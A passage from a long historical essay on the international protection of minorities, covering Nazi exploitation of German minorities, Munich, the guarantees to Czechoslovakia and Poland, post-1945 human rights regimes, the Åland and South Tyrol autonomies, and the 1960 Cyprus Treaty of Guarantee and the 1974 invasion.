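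The Nazis also took control of the minorities' organizations. An article by Andrzej Moykowski in the 1933 review of the Institute for the Study of Minority Problems describes how this began. The institute was Polish and had an obvious interest in discrediting Germany, but Moykowski gives many names and quotes German publications. The head of the German institute for Germans abroad in Stuttgart lost his post, and its manager was beaten and dismissed. Several moderate minority leaders, from Latvia to Hungary, disappeared from the editorial board of the German minorities' main journal. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, instructed Germany's state governments to support work among the 30 million Germans he counted abroad.

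Nazi writers also changed the definition of a German. The older principle was that people belonged to a minority if they said they did, and Germany had defended a version of it before the Permanent Court in the Upper Silesian schools case in 1928. Moykowski quotes a Nazi theorist who defined Germans by descent instead. This implied that a German family in Bohemia owed its first loyalty to Germany, whatever its members wanted. In February 1938 Adolf Hitler told the German parliament that more than ten million Germans lived in two neighboring states, meaning Austria and Czechoslovakia, and that Germany had a duty to protect them, and in March he annexed Austria.

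### Henlein's demands at Karlsbad

Czechoslovakia had about three million Germans, most of them in the border districts known as the Sudetenland. They had real grievances. The state favored Czechs for public jobs, and the depression hit export industries in the German districts especially hard. But they also had schools, newspapers and elected representatives, and German parties sat in the government until the spring of 1938.

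Konrad Henlein, a gymnastics teacher, founded a movement for Czechoslovakia's Germans in 1933 that became the Sudeten German Party. It won about two-thirds of the German vote there in 1935. The German foreign ministry paid it 15,000 marks a month from 1935, according to a ministry memorandum of 1938. Historians disagree about how early Henlein became Hitler's agent. In public he professed loyalty to Czechoslovakia, but in November 1937 he wrote to Hitler that his party wanted to join all the Bohemian lands to Germany.

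At a meeting in Berlin on March 28, 1938, Hitler told Henlein to make demands that the Czechoslovak government could not accept. Henlein summed up the policy as always demanding so much that "we can never be satisfied", and Hitler agreed.

Henlein announced eight demands at Karlsbad on April 24. He wanted the Sudeten Germans to have equal status with the Czechs, legal personality as a national group, and a recognized territory of their own with full self-government and only German officials. He also demanded legal protection for Germans living outside that territory, compensation for injustices since 1918, and freedom to profess German nationality and the "German world view", by which he meant Nazism.

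Some of Henlein's demands, such as a fair share of public jobs, were compatible with the minority treaty of 1919. But together they would have put a Nazi party in control of the districts that contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. He was asking for something close to a second state inside Czechoslovakia, which went beyond the rights the treaty had given Germans as Czechoslovak citizens.

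Germany would reject any concession as insufficient, so the Czechoslovak government could expect much the same penalty whether it treated its Germans well or badly.

### The Runciman mission and Munich

France's alliance with Czechoslovakia obliged it to fight if Germany attacked. Britain had no such alliance, but it feared that a war involving France would draw it in. In the summer of 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, pressed Czechoslovakia to accept a mediator. The mediator, a former cabinet minister named Lord Runciman, arrived in Prague on August 3. Britain called him independent, although it had chosen him. He had no power to impose a settlement.

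Runciman's team pushed President Edvard Beneš toward concessions, and in early September Beneš offered a plan that granted nearly everything Henlein had asked for at Karlsbad. This embarrassed the Sudeten German Party, which needed a reason to refuse. On September 7 it broke off the talks over a scuffle in Moravská Ostrava in which one of its deputies said a mounted policeman had struck him. After Hitler gave a speech on September 12, riots broke out. The government declared martial law, and Henlein fled to Germany and called for annexation.

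Chamberlain flew to see Hitler on September 15 and accepted in principle that the German districts should leave Czechoslovakia. In his report, dated September 21, Runciman blamed Henlein's party for the final break and described Czech rule as petty and discriminatory but not terroristic. He nevertheless recommended transferring the frontier districts where Germans were a large majority. Nobody had shown that the minority's rights required the transfer, and Runciman had just watched its leaders reject self-government.

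The League's Assembly was meeting at the time, but the dispute never came before the Council as a minority case. On September 21, Soviet foreign minister Maxim Litvinov said in his address that delegates had rightly spent their time on what the League had not done rather than on what it had done (Litvinov (1938), in *Litvinov to the League of Nations*).

Germany, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich in the early hours of September 30 on the transfer of Czechoslovakia's border districts to Germany. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the conference. Over the next ten days, German troops occupied the districts, which contained nearly three million Germans and some 700,000 Czechs. The Czechs there became a minority in Germany, with no international guarantee of their rights.

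### The guarantee to what remained of Czechoslovakia

In return for the territory, Britain and France had offered to join an international guarantee of Czechoslovakia's new borders against unprovoked aggression. The guarantee would replace the country's existing alliances. An annex to the Munich agreement confirmed the offer, and Germany and Italy promised to add their own guarantees once Czechoslovakia had settled the claims of its Polish and Hungarian minorities.

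On October 4 a British minister, Sir Thomas Inskip, told the House of Commons that the government felt morally obliged to treat the guarantee as already in force. In private, ministers were looking for ways to limit it. At talks in Paris in November, Chamberlain and his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, suggested that the guarantee should operate only if three of the four powers agreed. If Germany attacked, Britain and France would then need Italy to side with them against Germany, its partner. The proposal closely resembled the collective guarantee that Lord Derby had described for Luxembourg in 1867. The French objected that it was less than the Czechs had been led to expect.

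Poland and Hungary took the territory they wanted in the autumn, but Germany and Italy still gave no guarantee. When Britain and France asked in February 1939 what Germany intended, it replied that the time was not right.

On March 13, 1939, Hitler told the Slovak leader, Jozef Tiso, that he would leave Slovakia to its fate if it did not declare independence from Czechoslovakia. Tiso could take this to mean that Hungary would invade. The Slovak parliament declared independence the next day. On March 15 German troops occupied the Czech lands, after Hitler threatened the elderly Czech president, Emil Hácha, that he would bomb Prague.

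Chamberlain told the Commons that afternoon that the Slovak declaration had ended "by internal disruption" the state whose borders Britain had proposed to guarantee. The government therefore no longer considered itself bound. Chamberlain described the order of events accurately but ignored Germany's part in them. By his reasoning, an aggressor could cancel a guarantee by breaking up the protected state before invading it.

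### The British guarantee to Poland

Germany could not plausibly present the occupation of Prague as the rescue of a German minority, and the occupation turned British opinion against further concessions. On March 31 Chamberlain promised that if any action clearly threatened Poland's independence and the Poles considered it vital to resist, Britain would at once give them all the support in its power. France joined the promise, which differed sharply in its terms from the guarantee to Czechoslovakia.

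| | Czechoslovakia, after Munich | Poland, from March 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| What Britain promised to protect | The new borders | Independence |
| What would trigger action | Unprovoked aggression | A clear threat that Poland chose to resist |
| Agreement Britain needed from others | Two of the other three guarantors, under its own proposal | None |
| Form | An offer that never became a treaty | A public promise, then a treaty on August 25, 1939 |
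| What Britain did | Declared itself released | Declared war |

The promise left little room for the kind of argument Chamberlain had used two weeks earlier, because Poland would decide when to resist. But Britain had no army that could reach Poland, and its military chiefs expected to restore Polish independence only by winning a long war. Kornat (2021) writes in *Poland and the Origins of the Second World War* that in May 1939 the Western powers decided that if Germany invaded Poland, they would not attack Germany from the west. That same month, the French commander promised the Poles a major offensive soon after mobilization.

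Some Western historians blame Beck for refusing to cooperate with the Soviet Union, the only power near enough to help. Kornat finds this judgment unfair but agrees that Poland deliberately chose the British guarantee over a bloc that included the Soviets. On August 23 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany and secretly agreed to divide Poland with it.

Hitler doubted that Britain and France would act. On August 22 he told his generals that the British and French leaders were "little worms" whom he had seen at Munich. The guarantee had some effect, since he postponed the invasion on August 25 after Britain signed its treaty with Poland and after Italy said it was not ready to fight. He attacked a week later. Britain and France declared war on September 3 but launched no serious offensive. The Soviet army invaded from the east on September 17, and Polish resistance ended in early October.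 By Kornat's reckoning, Poland did not recover its independence until 1989.

### Why did the system fail?

Beck's supporters thought that the minority treaties had given Germany a weapon. Germany used petitions to keep its quarrel with Poland before the Council, and it subsidized the minorities that sent them. Moykowski says that Germany's campaign at Geneva also won over much of the English press, which may have made British politicians readier to believe Henlein in 1938. But he says Germany also took up the cause of German minorities in Belgium, Denmark, France and Italy, none of which had a minority treaty. Germany made its largest gains after leaving the League, without relying on the treaties. The treaties probably helped Germany win sympathy, but it could have made the same claims without them.

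Another explanation is that the guarantors lacked the will to act. The events of 1933 and 1934 strongly support this, because the Council declined to investigate a massacre in Iraq and no power took Poland to court. Fear of Germany can't explain either decision, because its military was still too weak. At Munich and in the months that followed, guarantors also looked for ways out of their promises. Yet greater determination to enforce the minority treaties would not have stopped Hitler. It would have put more pressure on Czechoslovakia and Poland, which the treaties bound, and almost none on Germany. In 1938 Czechoslovakia needed an ally willing to defend its borders. Britain and France went to war for Poland in 1939, but they had neither the forces nor the plans to save it.

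The United Nations study took a third view, that minority protection was incidental to German aims. It argued that the treaties "clearly" did not cause Germany's desire for revenge and conquest, and that most members of minorities were fairly calm and loyal until Nazi propaganda raised the prospect of new borders. The study is too generous about how states treated their minorities, but German records support its view of Hitler. In November 1937 he told his military chiefs that he wanted Austria and Czechoslovakia to gain land and food. In May 1939 he told them that the dispute with Poland was about living space in the east, not Danzig, the German-speaking port he was publicly demanding.

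Hitler also ignored German minorities when supporting them was inconvenient. Germany said little in public about the Germans of Poland while it wanted good relations with Warsaw. In 1939, to please Italy, it agreed to resettle the German-speakers of South Tyrol instead of claiming their land, although Italy had treated them considerably worse than Czechoslovakia had treated the Sudeten Germans.

German ambitions are therefore the best explanation for the destruction of Czechoslovakia and Poland, but they cannot explain the League's failures over the Assyrians in 1933 and Poland's minorities in 1934. The League failed in those cases because the guarantors had little to gain by acting and risked losing a friendly government. The treaties also gave the Council a procedure only against states that mistreated their minorities. Even a determined Council would have had no procedure to use against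 a kin state that encouraged a minority to refuse every settlement.

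## Individual human rights in place of minority treaties after 1945, and two autonomies that lasted

The victors of 1945 replaced the League's minority system with individual human rights. The League's system had placed duties toward certain groups on some states, supervised by a political council, whereas the new one gave every state duties toward every person. Minority rights returned from 1966 onward, mostly in cautious wording, though Europeans also gained a court to which individuals could bring their own cases. Two minorities, in Finland's Åland Islands and Italy's South Tyrol, relied mainly on self-government.

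### Haiti's proposal

The individual rights model grew out of a reading of the minority treaties. André Mandelstam, a former Russian diplomat living in Paris, observed that some articles of the Polish treaty protected all inhabitants or all citizens, not only minorities. He first wanted every state to accept minority obligations. When Britain and France opposed this in 1925, he proposed a world convention based only on the general articles. Dalle Mulle and Bieling recount in *The Ambivalent Legacy of Minority Protection for Human Rights* that he persuaded a diplomatic academy in Paris to endorse the idea in 1928.

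Antoine Frangulis, a member of the academy who represented Haiti at the League, put the proposal to the Assembly's political committee in the autumn of 1933. The Bernheim case had just shown that the League could defend Jews in Upper Silesia but nowhere else in Germany. Frangulis pointed out that only 15 of the League's 56 members had minority obligations. His draft called for a convention guaranteeing life and liberty to every inhabitant of a state, and equality before the law to every citizen. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *All Nations Called on to Guarantee Human Political Rights* reports that an earlier version also provided for an international body to deal with minorities forced to emigrate.

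Several delegates praised the rights of man, but the Assembly only repeated its 1922 recommendation. Tabouillot (1934), in *Die Minderheitendebatte in der 6. Kommission der XIV. Völkerbundsversammlung*, dismissed this as a stopgap with no legal effect. His commentary sided with the German delegation throughout, but he was right on this point. Frangulis's 1933 draft did not specify who would hear complaints or what would happen to a state that broke the convention. He tried again in 1934 and failed again.

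### The Charter and the Universal Declaration

The United Nations Charter of 1945 committed members to promote human rights without distinction of race, sex, language or religion. It did not mention minorities, and it barred the organization from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

John Humphrey, the Canadian who prepared the first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, included an article that would have let minorities run their own schools and use their own language in court. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the Commission on Human Rights, thought the other articles already covered the matter and said that minority questions did not exist in the Americas. The Ukrainian delegate answered that a right to education did not give a child the right to be taught in his own language. In June 1948 the commission voted 10 to 6 to leave minorities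 out.

The same dispute arose during the drafting of the Genocide Convention, where one draft article would have made it a crime to destroy a group's language, religion or culture. France and Belgium argued that such protection belonged in the Declaration instead. Dalle Mulle and Bieling call this disingenuous, because the commission had removed the minority article from the draft Declaration four months earlier. The General Assembly's legal committee rejected the article on cultural genocide by 25 votes to 16. That December, the Soviet Union tried and failed to restore both provisions in the full Assembly.

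### Were the old treaties still in force?

Most of the minority treaties had never been formally repealed. In 1948 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Secretary-General whether they were still binding, and his staff replied in the *Study of the Legal Validity of the Undertakings Concerning Minorities* (1950). The study started from the rule that an obligation lasts until something ends it. It found that war only suspended treaties of this kind, and that the end of the League had not in itself released the states bound by them.

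The staff then applied *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a radical change of circumstances can end a treaty. The League had disappeared, the Charter now protected everyone, and borders and populations had moved. A majority of the League Council could no longer relax the obligations, which upset the balance of the original bargain. The staff therefore concluded that the treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia no longer applied and that the system as a whole had "ceased to exist". They made exceptions for the Lausanne rules on minorities in Greece and Turkey, and for Finland's promise to Sweden about the Åland Islands.

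The opinion had a weak point, evident from its own text. A state could not free itself by invoking changed circumstances without the consent of the other parties or a ruling from a competent international body, and no court ever ruled on the question.

The staff reasoned differently about the Germans whom Poland and Czechoslovakia had allowed to stay. They argued that since the Potsdam agreement entitled those governments to expel the Germans, it must also have entitled them to keep the Germans without special rights. The staff feared that requiring such rights would encourage states to expel people they might otherwise tolerate. But on this reasoning, a minority could lose its protection because its government had been allowed to do something worse to it.

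### Why the model changed

Supporters of universal rights had a good argument from principle. Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer whose draft bill of rights influenced Humphrey, wrote in 1945 that a universal bill would remove the main objection of the states bound by the old system. Jacob Robinson, a lawyer in New York, added that it would end the resentment of majorities, who had no right to complain to Geneva. According to *Decline of the International Protection of Minority Rights*, other wartime writers hoped that states would accept duties more readily if these no longer implied inferiority. These arguments explain why the new rules were universal, but not why they protected individuals rather than minorities. Lauterpacht's own draft contained an article on minorities that would have applied everywhere.

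The historian Mark Mazower gives a second explanation in an interview for the Open University's *The problem with Individual rights*. He says the great powers had come to believe that German minorities started the war, so they gave up on minorities, condoned the expulsions and deliberately dismantled the legal system that had protected such groups. Dalle Mulle and Bieling object that Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, all formerly bound by the treaties, wanted minority protection in the Declaration. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Poland and Czechoslovakia were following Moscow's lead by 1948 and had already removed most of their Germans. The Soviet Union had deported whole nationalities during the war, and it found minority rights useful for attacking the United States and the colonial empires.

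Mazower also argues that the new system suited the powers because it required little of them, and he calls it "largely verbal and rhetorical" in its early years. British policy fits this description. Moravcsik and Evrigenis (2003), in *Britain and the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Regime*, find that from 1945 to 1953 Britain consistently supported rhetorical commitments but not mandatory enforcement. An American government paper of January 1947 acknowledged that the treatment of Black Americans and Native Americans could invite international intervention.

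One difficulty with this argument is that the League's duties had hardly been enforceable and had never bound Britain, France or the United States. These powers were giving up only the burden of guaranteeing other states' promises. Universal rules would apply to them at home and in their colonies for the first time, which gave them a strong reason to keep those rules weak. They had dropped religious liberty from the League Covenant in 1919 for much the same reason.

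Dalle Mulle and Bieling best explain why the Declaration has no minority article, because their explanation comes from the delegates themselves. Many Western and Latin American governments wanted to remain free to assimilate people. Brazil's delegate worried that immigrants who could keep using their own language would not learn Portuguese. France's Pierre Ordonneau attributed his country's homogeneity to the rigorous application of universal rights. Mazower's argument better explains why there was no court to enforce the rights that the Declaration did include.

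Jones's 1949 law article *National Minorities* distinguishes two kinds of minority, which helps show what was lost when individual rights replaced minority treaties. Some minorities exist because the majority discriminates against them, as Germany did against many Jews who had thought of themselves simply as Germans. Equal individual rights, if enforced, would give such minorities most of what they need. Others want to preserve a language or a way of life, which can require schools that a ban on discrimination does not provide.

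### What returned, and who enforces it

Minority rights reappeared in Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966 and which took effect in 1976. States may not deny members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language with other members of their group. The wording mostly prohibits interference, whereas Poland had promised in 1919 to provide primary teaching in minority languages. The article also covers only states in which minorities "exist", and France declared that it did not apply to France.

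Still, a person can now complain without finding a government to take up the case, provided the state has accepted the procedure. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman in Canada, lost her legal status as an Indian, and with it her right to live on her reserve, because she married a non-Indian man. In 1981 the UN's Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, found that Canada had violated Article 27. The committee's findings are not formally binding, but Canada changed the law in 1985.

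Western Europe went further with the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950. Its court in Strasbourg opened in 1959, and since 1998 anyone in a member state has been able to petition it after trying the national courts. The court's judgments bind the state. But the convention has no article on minority rights, only a ban on discrimination that mentions membership of a national minority. In a 1968 judgment on French-speaking families in Flanders, the court held that the right to education did not include a right to state schooling in the parents' chosen language.

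After the wars in Yugoslavia began, European governments added two weaker institutions. In 1992 they created a High Commissioner on National Minorities, now part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The commissioner works to prevent conflicts and does not judge individual complaints. When a new law on foreigners alarmed Estonia's Russian-speakers in 1993, the first commissioner, Max van der Stoel, shuttled between the government and local leaders and helped get the law amended. Erik Colban had worked in much the same way for the League, but van der Stoel had an explicit mandate and could meet the minority openly.

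The Council of Europe, to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened its Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities for signature in 1995. The convention covers schools, languages and public life, though many of its duties apply only "as far as possible". France and Turkey have never signed it, and Greece has signed but not ratified it.

| Body | Who can start a case | Who decides | What follows a breach |
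|---|---|---|---|
| League Council, ordinary procedure | A Council member | Governments, including the accused, unanimously | Persuasion |
| UN Human Rights Committee | An individual, if the state has agreed | Independent experts | Published findings |
| Strasbourg court | An individual or a state | Judges, by majority | A binding judgment, often with compensation |
| High Commissioner | The commissioner | The commissioner | Advice, usually confidential |
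| Framework Convention | Nobody; states report regularly | Independent experts, then governments | Published recommendations |

The Strasbourg court removed two of the League's worst defects, the need for a government sponsor and the accused state's veto. Enforcement is still political, because a committee of member governments checks whether states have paid compensation and changed their laws. In 2024 it closed 894 cases, but about 3,900 were still pending at year's end, more than four years' work at that pace. These figures exclude Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022. Many pending cases are recent, so the backlog does not measure outright defiance.

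A state can resist the Court's judgments for years, as Greece has. In 2007 and 2008 the Court ruled that Greece had violated freedom of association by refusing to register, or by dissolving, associations of Muslims in Western Thrace whose names described them as Turkish or as a minority. Greece changed its procedural law in 2017 so that the associations could apply again, but its courts rejected them again. The committee can criticize Greece and ask the Court to confirm that Greece has not complied. Its main remaining options are suspension and expulsion, and expulsion would eventually end the minority's access to the Court.

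### The Åland Islands

The Åland Islands lie between Finland and Sweden. When Finland became independent in 1917, almost all of the islands' roughly 25,000 inhabitants spoke Swedish, and they wanted to join Sweden. In June 1921 the League Council awarded the islands to Finland. Finland and Sweden then agreed on guarantees for the islanders' language and culture, and the Council promised to supervise these guarantees.

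The guarantees were unusually concrete. Public schools would teach in Swedish. Finns who moved to the islands would have to wait five years to vote in local elections, and the islanders could buy back land sold to outsiders. Finland had to forward complaints from the islands' elected assembly to the Council and add its own comments. The islanders therefore had an official body to speak for them, which most minorities under the League lacked. A separate treaty kept the islands demilitarized and neutral, so Sweden did not have to fear a foreign base there.

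The League's guarantee lapsed with the League. The 1950 United Nations study treated Finland's duty to the international community as suspended until the UN decided to take over the League's role, which it never did. Finland's duty to Sweden survived, partly because the two countries had not fought each other in the war.

That promise probably mattered less than Finnish law. Finland can change the autonomy law only with a constitutional majority in its own parliament and the consent of the islands' assembly. Finland also had little to gain from breaking its promise (a small *g* in the earlier model), because the islanders make up about half a percent of its population and Swedish is a national language on the mainland too. The League helped mainly at the start, by giving Sweden and the islanders a reason to accept a decision that went against them.

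### South Tyrol

Italy had much more to gain from breaking its promises in South Tyrol. The Fascists had closed the German schools in this formerly Austrian province and encouraged Italians to move there. On September 5, 1946, Italian prime minister Alcide De Gasperi and Austrian foreign minister Karl Gruber agreed that South Tyrol would stay in Italy. In return, its German-speakers would have equal rights, schools in their own language and regional self-government. The Allies attached the agreement to Italy's peace treaty.

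The text did not fix the borders of the self-governing region. In 1948 Italy joined South Tyrol to the larger Italian-speaking province of Trento and gave most of the powers to the combined region, where Italians had a majority. Italy had formally granted autonomy, but German-speakers complained that Italians still got most public jobs and housing, and in 1957 some 35,000 people rallied for separation from Trento.

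Austria, which had recovered full sovereignty in 1955, took the dispute to the UN General Assembly. On October 31, 1960, the Assembly urged the two countries to negotiate and, if that failed, to use another peaceful method such as the International Court of Justice. The resolution did not find that Italy had broken the agreement, but it helped Austria because Italy could no longer plausibly treat the matter as purely domestic.

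Some South Tyroleans had lost patience, and on the night of June 11, 1961, militants blew up dozens of electricity pylons. Bombings continued on and off until 1988. In all, about 360 attacks killed 21 people, including several militants. In September 1961 Italy appointed a commission of Italian- and German-speakers to study reforms. The attacks may have hurried the Italian government, but they also gave it a grievance against Austria, where some of the militants had taken refuge. Because of the violence, Italy blocked Austria's talks with the European Economic Community in 1967, which gave Austria its own reason to restrain the militants and reach a settlement.

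In 1969 the two governments agreed on a package of 137 measures and a timetable. The main German-speaking party accepted it with just under 53 percent of the votes at its congress. A new autonomy statute took effect in 1972 and moved most of the region's powers to the province, where German-speakers are a majority. The province now keeps about nine-tenths of the taxes collected there. Public jobs are divided among German-, Italian- and Ladin-speakers in proportion to each group's size, as measured by residents' own declarations of their language group. Critics object that this makes people choose one group.

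Austria did not declare the dispute over until June 1992, after Italy had carried out the package. It thus avoided the powers' mistake with Romania in 1880, when they gave up their leverage too early. Austria and Italy had also agreed that future disputes over the 1946 agreement could go to the International Court of Justice.

### What the two arrangements share

In both places the minority is a majority in its own territory, so an elected assembly can run the schools rather than petition for them. Detailed rules, which the national government cannot easily change alone, protect the assembly's powers. Both minorities live in prosperous democracies, and neither is large enough to threaten control of the state. These conditions would be hard to reproduce for scattered groups such as the Jews of interwar Poland.

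Formal self-government was not enough to protect the Greeks of Imbros or the South Tyroleans in 1948. It also could not protect a territory from a kin state that wanted to annex it. Lithuania granted autonomy to the mostly German-speaking Memel Territory in a 1924 convention with Britain, France, Italy and Japan, but Germany took Memel by ultimatum in March 1939. Sweden and Austria also cared about people across the border who spoke their language, but they had agreed not to change the border and had no realistic prospect of moving it by force. Italy could therefore meet Austrian demands about schools or public jobs without losing South Tyrol.

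## The Cyprus Treaty of Guarantee, 1960 to 2026

Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed Cyprus's independence and constitution in 1960. Greece and Turkey were also the kin states of the island's two main communities, and Turkey was able to change the border by force. In 1974 Greek officers overthrew the Cypriot president, and Turkey invaded, citing its rights as a guarantor. The island has been divided ever since, and all three powers still call themselves guarantors.

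### The settlement of 1960

Cyprus had about 556,000 people when it became independent of Britain. *Cyprus*, Kyle's report for the Minority Rights Group, puts the Greek share at 80 percent and the Turkish share at just under 19 percent. The Turkish Cypriots lived all over the island and were not a majority in any part of it. In the 1950s Greek Cypriot guerrillas had fought the British for union with Greece, and Turkish Cypriots had responded by demanding partition, so independence was hardly anyone's first choice.

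The Greek and Turkish governments agreed on the outline at Zurich in February 1959, and Britain and the leaders of the two communities accepted it in London days later. Cyprus would have a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each with a veto over foreign affairs, defense and security. Turkish Cypriots would hold three of the ten ministries and 30 percent of the seats in parliament. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and the Turkish members, and nobody could amend the constitution's "Basic Articles". Kyle explains that Turkish Cypriots see themselves as a second, equal community, not a minority, so rights like those in the treaties of 1919 would not have satisfied them.

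In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Cyprus promised to respect its constitution and never to unite with another state. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its independence and the Basic Articles, and undertook to prohibit, as far as they could, any activity that promoted union or partition. Like France and Prussia in Belgium, Greece and Turkey were both guarantors and bound parties. The barrister Alper Ali Riza, writing in the Cyprus Mail (2025), thinks they were chosen for this dual role because only the "motherlands" had enough influence over their own communities to make them keep the bargain. Britain's main interest was the two military bases it kept on the island, which the other parties promised to respect.

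### What Article IV allows

Article IV requires the guarantors to consult after a breach about the "representations or measures" needed to end it. If joint action proves impossible, each has the right to "take action" alone, but its "sole aim" must be to restore the order the treaty created. The guarantors therefore have a duty to consult but no duty to act, either jointly or individually.

The treaty does not say whether "action" includes force. Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, takes the drafting history from Stephen Xydis, who interviewed the Greek negotiators. At Zurich, Turkey wanted the text to mention "military" action. The Greeks objected that the UN Charter allowed military action only by decision of the Security Council, if at all. The two sides settled on "action", though the Turks still had force in mind as a last resort. The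 omission of "military" supports the Greek reading, but this account also suggests that the Greeks knew how Turkey would read the text. The conference kept no official record that could settle the matter.

The Charter bans force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and its Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. Defenders of Turkey's reading answer that Cyprus consented in advance. States had granted rights to intervene before, as Cuba did to the United States in 1903, and the Oxford lawyer Ian Brownlie still thought such rights lawful in 1963. Opponents reply that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can override. A legal opinion on the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs website concedes that the ban has this status today, but argues that lawyers still disputed the idea of peremptory norms in 1960 and that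 the later rules do not apply retroactively.

That reply does not address Article 103, which already bound all three guarantors in 1960. Consent is Turkey's better argument, but a signature from 1960 is a weak basis for landing an army against the wishes of a later government. The British international lawyer Elihu Lauterpacht advised the Cypriot government in January 1964 that the treaty was valid but did not authorize armed intervention. No international court has decided the question.

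### The breakdown of 1963–64

The two communities soon quarreled over taxes, town councils and public jobs. In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen constitutional amendments that would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on December 21. Several hundred people died over the following months, most of them Turkish Cypriots, and about 25,000 Turkish Cypriots fled to armed enclaves.

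The Turkish Cypriot ministers and members of parliament stopped taking part in the government. Turkish Cypriots say the other side drove them out, while Greek Cypriots say they left to prepare for partition. The government carried on without them and changed laws that had required their consent. It invoked a doctrine of necessity, which lets a state depart from its constitution to keep essential services running. The legal opinion on the Turkish ministry's site calls the necessity "largely self-induced". That is fair at least of the amendments, since Makarios had chosen to reopen the settlement after three years.

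At first the guarantors acted together, as the treaty provided. They set up a joint truce force under British command in late December, and British soldiers patrolled a ceasefire line through Nicosia. Britain did not want to police the island for long, and UN peacekeepers took over in March 1964, but nobody restored the constitution.

Turkey prepared to invade in June 1964 but held back after US President Lyndon Johnson warned that its NATO allies might not defend it if the Soviet Union became involved. In 1967, after Greek Cypriot forces attacked two places where Turkish Cypriots lived, Turkey threatened to invade again, which made Greece withdraw thousands of soldiers it had secretly sent to the island. Turkey is only 43 miles from Cyprus, so its threats were believable (a high *q* in the earlier model). They probably limited the violence against Turkish Cypriots, but they did not restore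 the share in government that the treaty guaranteed.

### The coup and the two Turkish offensives

By 1974 Makarios had stopped pursuing union with Greece, and the military junta in Athens wanted to get rid of him. On July 15 the Cypriot National Guard, which had Greek officers, attacked the presidential palace. Makarios escaped, and the British flew him to London. The plotters replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a former guerrilla whom Turkish Cypriots hated for his part in the fighting of 1963. According to Glafkos Clerides, a later president whom Kareklas quotes, the plotters planned to unite most of the island with Greece and let Turkey have the rest.

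Turkish Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit flew to London on July 17 and asked Britain to act jointly with Turkey. Britain refused, and Turkish troops landed on July 20. *Cyprus Crisis 1974-75 Political-Juridical Aspects* puts the invading force at about 40,000 men and 300 tanks, though only a few thousand men arrived on the first day.

The junta collapsed on July 23, a day after a ceasefire. Sampson resigned, and Clerides, the speaker of parliament, became acting president, as the constitution provided. The three guarantors met in Geneva, and Clerides and the Turkish Cypriot leader, Rauf Denktaş, later joined them. Turkey, which then held only a small area in the north, demanded about a third of the island for the Turkish Cypriots. Clerides asked for a day and a half to consult, but Turkey refused. It attacked again on August 14 and within three days held about 36 percent of Cyprus, twice the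 Turkish Cypriots' share of the population.

Estimates of the number of Greek Cypriots who lost their homes in the north range from about 160,000 to 200,000, at least a third of their community. Between 40,000 and 60,000 Turkish Cypriots moved from the south to the north, most of them by the end of 1975. Kyle had noted that a federation was impractical in 1960 because the two communities were so mixed. The Turkish army had now separated them, much as the population exchange of the 1920s had separated Greeks and Turks, but this time without any agreement.

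### Did the guarantors keep the treaty?

Greece broke the treaty by organizing a coup against the state it had guaranteed. Whether Turkey also broke it is more complicated, and the answer differs for its two offensives.

| Condition in Article IV | Landing of July 20 | Offensive of August 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A breach of the treaty | The coup | The coup government had gone, but the 1960 constitution was still not working |
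| Consultation | With Britain, not with Greece | With both, until Turkey ended the talks |
| Joint action impossible | Britain had refused | Doubtful, since Clerides had asked only for more time |
| Sole aim of restoring the settlement | Uncertain | No |

Kareklas, who rejects Turkey's legal case, objects that Turkey never consulted Greece before landing. This is technically correct, but the Greek government had just overthrown Cyprus's constitution, and Turkey could hardly have planned with Greece to restore it. Turkey's aim is a more serious problem for its case. On the day of the landing, Ecevit said the operation fulfilled a legal responsibility, but he would not say whether Turkey would restore Makarios or withdraw its troops. Even so, on July 29 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accepted that Turkey had exercised a treaty right. Its members abandoned this view after the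 August offensive.

Turkey's best argument for its second offensive, in August, is that Clerides's return restored only the Greek Cypriot government of 1964 to 1974, not the partnership of 1960. Turkish Cypriots outside the Turkish army's small zone were also in danger. Greek Cypriot gunmen murdered about 200 of them in several villages in mid-August, after the offensive had begun. But Turkey demanded a separate territory instead of a return to the 1960 constitution. It then took that territory, although it had promised to prohibit partition. In 1983 the Turkish Cypriots declared an independent state, the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognizes. The UN Security Council found the declaration incompatible with the Treaty of Guarantee.

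Britain kept to the letter of the treaty, since it had consulted Turkey and had no duty to do more. When a parliamentary committee asked James Callaghan, the foreign secretary in 1974, whether Britain had had the right to use force, he answered, "I dare say legally we had." The committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had had the right, the moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene, and had stayed out "for reasons which the government refuses to give". Some members of parliament thought the committee one-sided. According to Hansard (1976), the Conservative Jim Spicer complained that its report ignored the persecution of Turkish Cypriots before 1974, and the minister, Roy Hattersley, rejected isolating Turkey.

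The government had some good reasons for caution. A joint landing would have put British troops beside one NATO ally against forces led by another ally's officers, and the United States opposed the use of force. The coup did not threaten the British bases, so Britain's stake (*v*) was small compared with the risks of intervening. But by refusing, Britain gave up any say in where the Turkish army would stop. Lord Caradon, who had signed the treaty for Britain as Sir Hugh Foot, told the House of Lords in 1983 that he had watched events in Cyprus with "dismay and shame".

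### How the guarantee became an obstacle

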